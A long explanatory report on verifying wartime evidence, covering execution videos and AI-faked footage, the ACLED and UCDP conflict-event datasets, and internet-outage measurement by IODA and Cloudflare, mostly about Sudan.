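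Verification also corrected a mistake about where one killing took place. Several accounts posted a video of a gunman shooting an elderly man in a building full of bodies, and some said the building was the Saudi Hospital. CIR matched it to the Faculty of Medical Laboratory Science at El Fasher University. The error matters even though mass killings were reported at both places, because a defence lawyer could use it to discredit everything else said about the hospital. CIR's verified video from the hospital shows Dagalo there on 4 November, a week after the killings there, but CIR did not verify any footage of the killings themselves.

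### When nobody films or posts

The 16 men filmed being shot near the wall are a tiny fraction of the more than 6,000 people whose killings the UN documented over three days. Video can be excellent evidence of a particular death but give little help in estimating the total.

The deaths shown online are also an unrepresentative sample. Fighters film what they are proud of, and supporters of the other side repost whatever makes those fighters look bad. Several of the execution videos that CIR used came from pro-army accounts, which have little reason to publicize the army's crimes. The Berkeley Protocol warns of a similar bias in searches about rape, which may turn up little about male victims, older women or rape within marriage.

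Investigators also depend on the platforms. The TikTok account of Edres Kafuti, an RSF field commander who had filmed himself mocking two detainees, disappeared after 26 October. CIR has the video only because it saved a copy.

After the first days, little new footage appeared. The RSF announced on 30 October that it had arrested Abu Lulu, following an outcry over the videos, and his case may lead other perpetrators to stop filming. RSF accounts, meanwhile, showed a calm city. By February 2026, CIR reported, very little new open-source information had emerged from El Fasher. Like the lack of new graves, this could mean less killing or better concealment, or that few people still had a phone and a connection.

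Some fighters may keep filming but not post the videos. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Kutum massacre*, journalists obtained unpublished execution videos that RSF members had filmed in another Darfur town. They verified the videos and the victims' identities by interviewing more than 25 witnesses and insiders on both sides. This was slower than searching Telegram and required people willing to talk.

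### Forged and altered footage

Investigators must deal with footage of things that never happened, as well as missing footage. Some of the most specific figures come from Ukraine. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos between June and August 2026. Detection software gave a high-confidence result for only ten of them. It didn't necessarily miss the other 25, because some of those might be genuine. Nobody can work out the software's error rate without knowing which videos were actually altered.

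The method of forgery matters more than the number of fakes, because in some of these videos forgers had inserted soldiers with flags into real footage. An investigator could match every building correctly and still conclude that Russia had captured a village it had never entered. The Russian army reportedly removed a regiment commander for presenting AI-manipulated videos as evidence of advances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). If so, some of the fakes may have been meant for his superiors.

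The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 15, 2026* (2026) describes a batch of Russian footage that mixed probably AI-generated clips with old ones the Russian source presented as recent. Geolocation would not expose the old clips, because the locations are correct, but careful dating might.

It is harder to tell how common AI footage is. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* searched Community Notes, which X users write to add context to misleading posts. More than 5,000 notes mentioned AI-generated content in the first weeks of the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. The share of notes mentioning it had risen from 1.5 per cent around the 2024 US election to between 7 and 8 per cent. These figures measure how often users suspected AI, and some of those suspicions were wrong. The search terms also included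 "bot" and "bots", so some notes were probably complaints about automated accounts, but the search terms alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise.

Experts can disagree about whether a video is genuine even when nobody doubts the event it appears to show. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera footage of an Israeli strike in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Some investigators geolocated it and declared it genuine, while specialists in AI detection found blurring and odd movement that suggested manipulation, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. The strike was real and well documented, but the disagreement about the video was never resolved. The article, written by staff of the human rights organization WITNESS, concludes that a correct location shows only that an event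 could have happened there.

They also found that detection tools do badly on compressed, noisy video, which is what a phone in Darfur usually produces. Chatbots did worse in their tests. Given an entirely artificial video of a "Gaza border", ChatGPT suggested border crossings where it might have been filmed. Gemini correctly identified Kyiv as the location of a photograph of a missile strike, but changed its answer to Los Angeles when the question implied that the photograph showed the fires there. Those were 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but an investigator should still be wary of any tool whose answer changes with the wording of the question.

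Fakes also give people an excuse to dismiss real evidence. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a case from Iran. After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but it was later verified as authentic. An armed group can easily make the same accusation about any clip, while an investigator may need days to answer it.

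### Whether corroboration is enough

Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat told The Verge that his group's methods still work because they rest on "provenance and context, not just pixels", although there is far more noise than before. The WITNESS paper likewise recommends publishing each step of the work, putting people with local knowledge in charge, and using several independent sources.

Several clips of the same event are stronger evidence than one if their sources are independent. Suppose any given clip has a one-in-ten chance of being fake. If three unconnected people filmed the event, the chance that all three clips are fake is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one person produced all three, the chance could still be one in ten.

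By this test, the evidence from the wall at El Fasher is strong. One video of the fighting came from a pro-army account, the drone footage came from a pro-RSF account, and commercial satellites photographed the burned vehicles. A forger would have had to deceive both sides and the satellite companies. Bellingcat's *Geolocating Darfur Killings of Those Escaping Al Fashir* also used more than a dozen videos to locate a mass killing of more than 80 people near the city. But if two teams analyse the same clips, their agreement supports the analysis without showing that the clips are authentic. Teams also sometimes disagree. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, several visual investigations contradicted one another, as Columbia Journalism Review notes, and some news organizations had to issue corrections.

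Another proposed remedy is to attach a signed record of origin to each file, under a standard called C2PA. This may help news agencies, but even their own systems can remove the record. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* describes a newsroom where first the software that imported photographs and then the publishing system stripped it out. Fighters who film their own crimes have little reason to use the standard.

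The hardest clips to corroborate come from isolated villages, with no other footage, no clear satellite image and no reachable witness. A few years ago, an investigator might reasonably have published such a clip after matching the buildings and shadows, but now she would also need some other reason to believe that the people in it were there.

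## Conflict event datasets and what they leave out

Compilers of conflict event datasets try to list every violent incident in a war, whereas video investigators examine a few killings closely. Each entry gives a date, a place and usually a number of dead. Two widely used datasets come from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (Renninger, Marin and colleagues, 2026) uses ACLED data on 159,057 events in Africa from 2010 to 2022. No team could visit that many sites, so compilers rely mostly on other people's reports, and the datasets leave out incidents that those reports miss.

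### From a witness to a row

South Sudan has no reliable death registration. The political scientist Sophia Dawkins told Every Casualty Counts, an organization concerned with recording war victims, that after an attack a chief may write the names of the dead on a scrap of paper and carry it to a UN base. She suspects that such lists are among the most accurate records of dead civilians. But journalists often work by phone from Juba, the capital, and human rights investigators arrive later. Both tend to call the same local official, and each other, so three published reports may all depend on one man's account.

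Suppose gunmen kill 19 people in a village near a South Sudanese town. The chief lists all 19. A reporter in Juba reaches a county official, who says that several people died near the town last week and that he doesn't know who attacked them. The reporter publishes this, and an ACLED coder reads it.

Under the rules in ACLED's codebook, the coder enters an attack on civilians by an "Unidentified Armed Group (South Sudan)". She uses the town's coordinates and a date in the middle of the week, and codes both as approximate. For "several" deaths she enters 3, or 10 if the circumstances suggest a high toll. She would enter 12 for "dozens", according to ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023), and 0 if the report didn't mention deaths. A reader of the data can't tell whether a 0 means that nobody died or that the report left out the death toll.

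ACLED's row for the attack records 3 deaths instead of 19. If a UN report later names the militia and gives the full toll, ACLED will correct the row, perhaps months or years after the attack. Researchers who download the data at different times may then get different totals for the same week.

A UCDP coder would probably leave the attack out at first. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as the use of armed force by an organized actor that directly kills at least one person. When the victims are civilians, the attacker must be a government or a group that has announced a name. Even after the UN report, UCDP would include the attack only if the militia had killed at least 25 civilians in some calendar year. Once the militia had reached that threshold, UCDP would also include its other known killings of civilians, even those from years with fewer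 deaths.

The coordinates in both datasets look more exact than they are. ACLED gives four decimal places (about 11 metres) and UCDP gives six (about 11 centimetres), but the point usually marks the centre of a town or village. This can mislead anyone who maps the data. Renninger and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of recorded violent events in North and West Africa lie within a kilometre of a road. Part of that figure probably comes from coders placing attacks at the nearest town, although armed groups also fight over roads and reporters travel along them.

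### Two sets of rules

ACLED tries to record political disorder in general, including protests and some non-violent developments. UCDP records only lethal violence, in three categories: state-based conflict, in which a government fights an organized opponent; non-state conflict between other organized groups; and one-sided violence, in which a government or organized group deliberately kills civilians. Högbladh writes that UCDP aims to make conflicts comparable across the world rather than to give the most complete picture of any one of them.

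| Rule | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deaths | None | One per event, and 25 in at least one year for the pair of opponents or the group killing civilians |
| Civilians killed by an unnamed group | Included | Generally left out |
| Conflicting death tolls | Lowest reported figure | Low, best and high estimates |
| Who died | One total per event | Separate figures for each side, civilians and unknown |
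| Vaguest location accepted | Part of a country | A whole country |
| Vaguest date accepted | A month | A year |
| Releases | Weekly | Yearly, with provisional monthly data |

Some of these rules affect the number of events as well as the number of deaths. ACLED records five battles if two forces fight in a town for five days, but only one if they fight with rifles in the morning and artillery that afternoon. The number of events may therefore rise because fighting lasted longer, or only because reporters began giving exact dates.

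UCDP's threshold also affects where its coders look. They search again when a conflict is just short of the 25 deaths needed for inclusion. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a conflict with 23 known deaths will get more attention than one with eight, even if the one with eight is worse documented.

### Civilian deaths in Mexico

In a 2023 comparison of event datasets, ACLED researchers wrote that ACLED had recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, while UCDP had recorded 28. They attributed the difference to UCDP's definitions. Anonymous gangs do much of the killing on behalf of cartels, and journalists who name them risk their lives, so a dataset that requires a named perpetrator would miss many victims.

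UCDP's director, Magnus Öberg, disputed the comparison in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025). He explained that the figure of 28 covers only one-sided violence. UCDP counts deaths in fighting between cartels as non-state conflict, and some of those dead are civilians too. Across both categories, it recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year. Its coders identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and classed the rest as unknown.

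UCDP's data are therefore consistent with anything from 110 civilian deaths to about 18,700, and ACLED's 6,739 is within that range. The projects differ mainly in how much they infer about the people killed. ACLED also treats people as civilians if they were unarmed and unable to fight back when attacked, including off-duty soldiers and prisoners. A cartel gunman shot in his bed would presumably count as a civilian. UCDP would record him as a gang member if a source said he was one, and as unknown otherwise.

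UCDP recorded more than twice as many deaths in Mexico as ACLED, even though its definition is narrower. The ACLED researchers gave 6,739 as 81 per cent of all the violent deaths that ACLED had recorded there, which implies a total of about 8,320. One likely reason for the gap is that UCDP accepts a total for a whole province or country and marks it as imprecise, whereas ACLED won't enter a countrywide total until it can split the number into specific events.

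### The dispute between the two projects

The ACLED researchers argued more broadly that political violence keeps changing. Militias, gangs and state-backed vigilantes now do much of the killing, and a project with a fixed definition of armed conflict will miss them. In the Philippines in 2020, ACLED recorded at least 1,496 deaths, many of them in the government's drug war, while UCDP recorded 374. The researchers also accused UCDP of depending too heavily on international news.

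Öberg replied that UCDP had never set out to measure all political violence. Someone studying the causes of civil war would get worse data by mixing in drug killings, and nobody can measure a trend if the criteria for counting events keep changing. He objected that the ACLED researchers had used their own dataset as the standard for judging the others, which can show where datasets differ but not which one is wrong. He also said that UCDP finds events in more than a thousand sources a year, including local monitoring groups.

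Öberg is more convincing on Mexico. He also has a good answer on the Pokot, an ethnic group in Kenya whose militia the ACLED researchers said was missing from UCDP's data. UCDP lists nine conflicts between the Pokot and their neighbours, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED records. But the complaint about sources has some basis, because UCDP's codebook describes a monthly search that starts with global newswires and the BBC's translations of local news, before coders turn to specialized local sources. The Philippine example is also valid. Even if the drug war is outside UCDP's scope, anyone who relied on UCDP alone to find out who was killing Filipinos in 2020 would have missed most of the killings.

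Neither side is neutral. The ACLED researchers published their comparison in an academic journal. Öberg says two of the journal's reviewers recommended publishing his reply but the editor declined, so UCDP published it.

*The uncounted dead*, a 2025 article on Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, argues that UCDP consistently treats civilians killed by government bombardment as incidental deaths in battle. UCDP counts imprecise shelling or bombing as part of the armed conflict unless civilians were clearly the intended target. This rule tends to favour governments, because they own most of the aircraft and heavy artillery and often control the evidence of what their gunners intended. ACLED's ready-made civilian totals have a similar gap, because they omit people who died in crossfire or in strikes on military targets. A reader who uses either project's civilian figures to compare an army that bombs towns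 with a militia that shoots people at close range may underestimate the army's share of civilian deaths.

### Comparing the news with military records

Researchers can measure what the news misses only where someone else kept a fuller record. In Afghanistan, US and Coalition forces logged incidents in the SIGACTS database. *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) matched those records from 2008 and 2009 with UCDP events taken from international news. Only 53 per cent of events overlapped, according to *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024).

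Where the records did match, the death counts agreed fairly well, but the locations were less accurate. About 80 per cent of the reported locations were within 50 kilometres of the actual event, roughly the width of an average Afghan district. An earlier comparison of news and military records had found close agreement, but Weidmann showed that this agreement disappeared when he divided the map into the smaller areas that researchers often study. Military records also have gaps. Vesco and colleagues cite work on Iraq in which military sources mostly recorded combatant deaths, while journalists were more likely to report violence against civilians.

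Weidmann then used the Afghan records to test a claim about mobile phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had found more violence in parts of Africa with phone coverage, and argued that phones help armed groups organize. But phones also help witnesses reach journalists. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann checked which attacks on a military list of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear. When he used only the reported attacks, phone coverage seemed to increase violence, but the effect disappeared when he used the full military list.

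Weidmann also proposed a check for places without military records. The news will probably cover an attack that kills 20 people wherever it happens, so if phone coverage affects only reporting, its apparent effect on violence should shrink as attacks get deadlier. Weidmann found this pattern in the African data. According to *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026), Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied that the effect was stable across levels of severity and survived when they assumed that up to a quarter of events in areas without phone coverage were missing. A quarter may be too low, since only 28.5 per cent of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008 reached the international news, though the relevant figure is the difference in reporting between areas with and without phones. Whether phone coverage increases violence in Africa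 remains an open question, but the Afghan result is strong evidence that it can make violence appear to increase.

### Why one correction factor won't work

It is tempting to find out what share of events the news misses and scale every count up to match. This fails when the share varies from place to place:

recorded events = actual events × share reported

Suppose two districts each suffer 100 attacks, but the dataset records 60 from the district with phones and only 20 from the one without. An analyst who knows the true total is 200, not 80, multiplies both counts by 2.5 and gets 150 and 50. The total is now right, but both district counts are wrong, and the district with phones still looks three times as violent because multiplying both counts by the same number doesn't change their ratio.

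The analyst needs a separate factor for each district, and each factor changes whenever someone builds or destroys a phone tower. In Darfur, where the phone companies have stopped operating, the share of attacks that get reported may have fallen just as the violence got worse. To work out the factors, the analyst needs either another record of the same events, such as the Afghan military list, or capture-recapture, the method researchers used to estimate deaths in Khartoum from overlapping lists.

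The undercount also varies with the size of the event. Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's own coders how many people had probably died in events of different recorded sizes. They estimated from the answers that the true toll averages about twice the recorded figure for an event with one recorded death, but only about 30 per cent more for an event with 100. At those rates, a thousand recorded deaths would represent about 2,000 if each came from a separate event, but about 1,300 if they came from ten events of 100. These estimates rest on expert judgement, and they cover only events that UCDP already knows about.

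### Events that arrive late

Some missing events are added later. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. They needed weekly copies because ACLED's timestamp changes whenever someone edits a row.

By 30 June 2024, the data included 445 events for the week beginning 17 June, just over half of the 870 included by late December. Someone who compared the early figure with those for older, more complete weeks could easily have concluded that violence was falling sharply.

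Deadlier events generally appeared sooner. Protests appeared quickly, while battles and attacks on civilians were more likely to appear very late. In Sudan, many reports arrived within five weeks, few arrived around week 15, and then the rate rose again. ACLED also added some events in bulk. On 28 January 2025, it added 3,901 old events in South Sudan from a single company, more than twice the 1,738 it had recorded there for all of 2023.

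Analysts can partly correct for delay by using past delays to estimate how many recent events have yet to be recorded, a method called nowcasting. Razakason and colleagues warn that delays vary so much between countries that one model won't fit them all. ACLED has also started to use AI selectively to work more efficiently, according to Hart. That might shorten the time coders take, but not the time it takes a witness to reach a phone.

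Nowcasting can't recover events that never reach the dataset. In Sudan, an event's distance from the capital made almost no difference to how quickly it appeared in ACLED. But the study could include only events that eventually reached the dataset, so remote areas may still be poorly covered. The researchers suggest a similar reason why delays were, oddly, shorter in countries where journalists censored themselves more: the difficult stories there may never have come out at all.

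### Stories that fit

Reporters and investigators also choose what to cover. For *The problem of the missing dead* (2021), the political scientist Dawkins spent 40 hours interviewing 32 journalists, aid workers and human rights advocates who produce the source material on South Sudan for ACLED and UCDP. She found that journalists picked stories, and investigators sought out incidents, that matched what foreigners already believed the war was about. One journalist had struggled for years to sell stories about cattle conflicts, which were a complicated part of the war. If nobody buys those stories, the datasets will contain few cattle raids, and editors will have less reason to think the raids matter.

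Interviews can show how this bias arises but can't measure it, and South Sudan may be an extreme case. Dawkins concluded that the bias had no consistent size or direction, and that it may be impossible to estimate violence precisely from news data in the most volatile wars. If she is right, a bigger dataset from the same sources would not help much.

Perpetrators also try to keep events out of the record. In April 2014, opposition soldiers in the South Sudanese town of Bentiu killed hundreds of civilians sheltering in a mosque. According to accounts in a UN report, the soldiers then forced the few survivors to load the bodies onto a pickup truck and hide them in a drainage ditch. A UN investigator had to visit repeatedly over several months to establish what had happened. Dawkins told Every Casualty Counts that the case made her think of the many smaller killings that never get such an investigation.

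Conflict datasets record an event only if a witness's account reaches one of their sources and the event fits their criteria. At least four mayors were assassinated in Madagascar in 2020. ACLED recorded the killings, but UCDP did not because they fell outside its criteria. Even events that fit a category can be missed. ACLED has a category for troop movements, and peacekeepers in Darfur kept their own log of them. Öberg notes that when Croicu and Eck compared the two records, they found no troop movement that appeared in both. Presumably nobody who saw the movements that the peacekeepers logged told a source that ACLED uses. If an attack kills or scatters everyone who saw it, it may also go unrecorded, and the village will look peaceful on a map of the data.

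## Measuring internet connectivity from abroad

Outsiders can usually measure within minutes whether a country's networks are working, without relying on witnesses as conflict datasets do. The main public project for this is Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA). It began at CAIDA, a research group in San Diego, and moved to the Georgia Institute of Technology in August 2021, according to CAIDA's *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)*. Its website graphs the connectivity of countries, their regions and individual networks.

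### Three signals and their alarms

IODA's first signal comes from the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. Around 500 monitoring points send these announcements to two public archives. Every five minutes, IODA counts the blocks of 256 addresses reported by at least half of the monitoring points that have a near-complete view. If a network's blocks disappear from the count, the rest of the internet has lost its route to them. The operator may have withdrawn the route, or a router may have lost power.

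For active probing, IODA sends small test messages to about 4.2 million address blocks at least once every ten minutes and counts the blocks that respond. A drop in this count means machines have stopped responding, even if a route to them still exists.

The third signal comes from a network telescope, a set of roughly 500,000 unused addresses. Infected and misconfigured machines around the world constantly send stray traffic to these addresses. IODA filters out traffic with forged source addresses and counts how many different addresses in each country sent the rest. If a country's stray traffic suddenly stops, its machines have probably lost their connection to the outside.

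APNIC's *IODA* (2024), a post by the project's team, shows how the signals can distinguish two kinds of damage. When Cyclone Judy hit Vanuatu in March 2023, far fewer machines answered probes but the BGP signal held. This suggests that the operators' core equipment was still running while customers were cut off. When Cyclone Kevin struck two days later, the BGP signal fell too.

An alert fires when a signal drops too far below its recent median. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the thresholds below.

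| Signal | What IODA counts | Compared with | Alert fires below |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGP | Address blocks with a route | Previous 24 hours | 99% of the median |
| Active probing | Address blocks that answer | Previous 7 days | 80% of the median |
| Network telescope | Addresses sending stray traffic | Previous 7 days | 25% of the median |

In a country with 1,000 address blocks, losing 11 routes would trigger a BGP alert, but a probing alert would require more than 200 blocks to stop answering. Routes are normally very stable, whereas stray traffic varies with the time of day, so a strict threshold for the telescope would produce constant false alarms.

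IODA's staff then check the graphs and add an outage to their public list if they see a long, significant drop in two signals, or in one signal with confirmation from an outside source. They also look at unrelated countries, because the same dip on several continents probably means that one of IODA's own servers has failed.

### Counting traffic instead

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, measures internet use through its Radar service, which tracks the traffic reaching its network from each country and provider. IODA has also added figures from Google on the use of Google services, though these arrive at least two hours late.

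Traffic data are especially useful in Sudan because most people there go online by phone. Mobile operators typically put many phones behind a few shared addresses, and the phones don't usually answer probes. Cloudflare's *Effects of the conflict in Sudan on Internet patterns* (2023) shows that mobile devices produced 88 per cent of Sudan's traffic in late April 2023. On the war's second day, the telecommunications regulator ordered MTN Sudan, one of the main operators, to cut its service. Most measurement tools showed no disruption, according to AFEX, a network of African free-expression groups, but Cloudflare recorded a drop of almost 90 per cent in MTN's traffic for about ten hours.

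Traffic also changes when people change their behaviour. Sudan's traffic falls every evening in Ramadan as families break the fast. On 27 April 2023, traffic in Khartoum was about 76 per cent lower than two weeks earlier. Failed networks caused some of that loss and residents fleeing the city may have caused some too, but a traffic count can't separate the two.

### The blackout of February 2024

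On 2 February 2024, two of Sudan's largest internet providers, Sudatel and MTN Sudan, went offline. Cloudflare's data showed the disruption from 4:15 pm local time and IODA's from about 4:30, according to Access Now's *#KeepItOn in times of war*, a statement by a coalition against internet shutdowns. Zain, the third big operator, kept working in some areas until it also went offline on the night of 6–7 February.

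The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, put Sudatel's share of the internet market at 53 per cent and MTN's at 21 per cent, which leaves at most 26 per cent for Zain. But Zain had 47 per cent of mobile subscribers in 2017, according to the regulator's figures in Khalil (2025), a study of Sudan's wartime telecommunications for the digital rights group SMEX. The two figures for Zain are years apart and measure different things, but they leave real doubt about how many people lost their connection on the Friday and how many lost it only when Zain failed.

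It is also unclear how long the blackout lasted. Khalil's table gives nearly 10 days and the Internet Society gives 107, probably because they count different networks' returns as the end. According to Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* (2024), Sudatel's traffic began to return on 11 February and Zain's on 3 March, but MTN's had not returned by the end of March.

The measurements do show when the blackout began. Four industry sources told Reuters that the RSF started shutting down the networks on 5 February and finished two days later, according to The News International's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*. But by 5 February, Sudatel and MTN had already been offline for three days. The sources' end date fits the loss of Zain, so they may have been right that the RSF was responsible but wrong about the start date.

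### Why the data could not name the culprit

IODA's team says that IODA alone cannot determine the cause of an outage. A soldier switching off a router can leave the same trace as a generator running out of diesel. An outage in one country can also originate in another. When Sudatel failed in April 2023, Chad lost service too, because much of its connectivity runs through Sudatel, as the Internet Society's *Disruptions in Sudan* explains.

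The outage was not in dispute, but on 5 February 2024 Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation* (2024) still called the cause unclear. An RSF official denied responsibility and blamed the army. The operators apologized but cited only circumstances outside their control.

The evidence that the RSF caused the blackout came from human sources. Digital Rights Lab – Sudan, a watchdog group, cited sources who said that the RSF had taken over the providers' data centers in Khartoum. A senior telecom employee told Khalil that fighters had gone to the companies' headquarters and forced the companies to shut down. The RSF also had a motive. Business Day's *Sudan in the dark as RSF imposes network blackout* (2024) reported that RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur, which had been cut off for months. A telecom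 official blamed the Darfur outage on fuel shortages and dangerous working conditions, while Access Now's coalition cited reports that the army had caused it.

Some of these accounts may come from the same few telecom employees, but the RSF's responsibility is well supported because it controlled the buildings. The measurements help a little, because two companies are unlikely to run out of fuel within the same 15 minutes. The timing suggests a single cause, but not necessarily an armed raid on both, since Sudatel owns most of the national backbone and MTN might have depended on it. Service returned after Zain and Sudatel set up new data centers in Port Sudan, beyond the RSF's reach. This fits a seizure in Khartoum, but the move would also have solved a fuel shortage there.

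Timing can give stronger clues when a government cuts the internet on a schedule. Bischof and colleagues compared government-ordered national shutdowns with spontaneous outages from January 2018 to August 2021. About 74 per cent of the shutdowns that IODA recorded began exactly on the hour, local time. Roughly 68 per cent came exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one, compared with 0.17 per cent of spontaneous outages.

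The date also helps distinguish shutdowns from spontaneous outages. On a day without an election, a country had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a shutdown and a 0.2 per cent chance of a spontaneous outage, so without other evidence, a spontaneous outage was about twice as likely. On election days the chances were 1.6 and 0.3 per cent, so a shutdown was more than five times as likely as a spontaneous outage.

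Internet shutdowns during Sudan's school exams fit this pattern well. In April 2026, traffic fell between 13:45 and 17:15 on consecutive days, according to the Internet Society's *Sudanese internet connectivity curtailed during examination period*. MTN had already announced that it would suspend service on government instructions. The February 2024 blackout did not follow a regular schedule. Such a schedule would have suggested that the blackout was deliberate, but not who was responsible, and both armed forces were accused of cutting networks.

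### Shutdowns missing from IODA's list

*Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) compared IODA's list of outages with Access Now's, which draws on news, official orders, witnesses and measurement projects. The comparison covered national shutdowns of the whole internet, not of particular apps, between 2022 and 2024. Access Now listed 73 that IODA did not.

Cheek and colleagues also took the countries where Access Now had reported at least one national shutdown in a given year and counted those where IODA had documented a matching event that year. IODA had a match in 18 of 30 countries in 2021 but only 7 of 34 in 2024. Because a single match was enough for a country to count, IODA's list had none of the national shutdowns reported in the other 27 countries in 2024.

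By another measure, the list improved. The share of all Access Now's shutdowns, including local ones, that IODA matched rose from 13.3 per cent in 2021 to 33.9 per cent in 2024. Most of the gain came from local shutdowns, and India and Iran accounted for over 80 per cent of the local matches. The 2024 record was much better for India but worse for smaller or more chaotic countries.

Nearly all of the fall in country matches came between 2021, when 18 of 30 matched, and 2022, when 6 of 23 did. Such a sudden fall looks more like the result of a change at IODA than of a change in what dozens of governments were doing. IODA's website and measurement servers were offline from November 2021 to early February 2022 during the move to Georgia Tech, and the project switched to a different telescope. The old one watched about 16.8 million addresses, according to CAIDA, more than thirty times as many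 as the new one. Among the shutdowns IODA documented, the share with a visible drop in the telescope data fell from 96.2 per cent in 2018–2021 to 53.9 per cent in 2022–2024. Cheek and colleagues leave open how much of this decline is due to the new telescope and how much to changes in the shutdowns themselves.

### Gradual failures in wartime

Palestine had the most missed shutdowns, with 12, followed by Ukraine with 8, Myanmar with 6 and Sudan with 5. Access Now links the missed events in all four to armed conflict, and together they make up 42 per cent of the total.

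War tends to degrade a network gradually, whereas a ministry's shutdown order cuts it off at once. In Ukraine, from 28 November 2024, the probing signal fell from 100 per cent to about 90 and stayed there for days, which didn't trigger an alert because the threshold is 80 per cent. In one Sudanese case, the signal fell from 90 per cent to 40 over six days. More than half of the blocks that had been answering stopped, but without the sudden drop that alerts are designed to detect.

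Cheek and colleagues describe the Sudanese slide as hard for an algorithm to identify. Under the published rule, though, an alert might still have fired, but late. If the signal had been steady at 90 and then fallen evenly, it would have dropped below the alert level of 72 after a little over two days, while the seven-day median would have stayed at 90 for the first three and a half. If the same fall had taken five weeks, no alert would have fired, because the median would have fallen along with the signal. A decline that slow is quite plausible in a war that lasts for years, as towers run out of fuel one at a time.

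### Other things the sensors miss

Twelve of the missed events involved blocking particular providers. Senegal cut off two of these providers in mid-2023, and Cloudflare recorded their traffic falling almost to zero, but IODA's BGP and probing signals for the country barely moved. One of the two, Sudatel's Senegalese network, had only 10 or 11 address blocks answering probes, compared with about 540 at the country's biggest operator.

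In other cases, people lost service while their networks stayed reachable. For about two hours a day in June 2022, Google searches and Cloudflare traffic from Sudan fell sharply, then recovered just as quickly. Routes and probe replies hardly changed. Cheek and colleagues could not tell whether someone had filtered all traffic or blocked a large number of websites.

They suggest adding alerts based on Google and Cloudflare data. These would need some care, because about 40 per cent of national shutdowns recur roughly 24 hours apart, and software that uses the previous day as its baseline could treat a daily shutdown as normal.

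Another remedy is a more sensitive threshold. netidee's *Internet outage signals* describes a project on wartime Ukraine that flagged an anomaly when as few as 5 per cent of address blocks went offline. A national threshold of 5 per cent would have caught the drop to 90, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

The size of that drawback is hard to estimate, since nobody has a complete list of real outages. *Stitching the Internet's Blind Spots* (Künzig, Vollhardt and colleagues, 2026) merged IODA's automated records for 2024 with two other outage datasets and found that 81 per cent of IODA's events appeared in neither. Some of those must be false alarms, and others are presumably real failures that the other two projects missed or defined differently.

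### When nobody writes it down

IODA's data showed some of the 73 missing shutdowns, but IODA never listed them. In a few cases, including some in Iran and Sierra Leone, several signals had dropped and alerts had fired, but nobody at IODA documented the event. Cheek and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity for manual work. Access Now also cited IODA as a source for at least 15 of the missing events (more than 20 per cent), so somebody had evidently seen those shutdowns in IODA's graphs.

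The figure of 73 therefore overstates what the instruments can't detect, though it fairly measures what a researcher would miss by downloading the list without opening the graphs. The two problems also need different remedies, because another analyst could have recorded the Iranian shutdowns but would have found almost nothing to record in the BGP and probing signals for Senegal.

### Reachable, but doing what?

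A reply to a probe shows that a machine is switched on and connected, but not whether it belongs to a hospital, a bank or a militia, or what software it is running. BGP gives even less detail, since a route can stay up when every machine behind it is off. The telescope receives traffic from infected machines, but IODA only counts the senders. Working out who controls them takes other tools, such as malware sinkholes.

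Traffic data show a little about how people use the internet. After the war began, Cloudflare saw requests from Sudan for WhatsApp's domains fall and requests for Signal's rise by a similar amount. This is useful evidence of what people were worried about, but population-level data can't show what any one machine is doing.

IODA also issues alerts only when connectivity drops. If someone in Port Sudan connected a hundred new servers and ran an AI system on them, the number of machines answering probes might rise slightly, but IODA would not issue an alert. The servers might not answer at all, because, as Enayet and Heidemann (2024) point out in *Durbin*, active probing can't detect machines behind firewalls or on IPv6, the newer and much larger address system.

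### Satellite terminals

During the 2024 blackout, some Sudanese stayed online through Starlink. Journalists used it to keep reporting, according to CPJ's *‘Back to the dark ages’* (2024). The army supplied some of the satellite access in Omdurman's Karari district, across the Nile from Khartoum, according to Reuters' *Sudanese seek connections through Starlink after weeks of blackouts* (2024). RSF troops sold access in areas they controlled. The sister of one of Khalil's interviewees went online from a hotel in Port Sudan, where an hour cost about 10,000, presumably Sudanese pounds.

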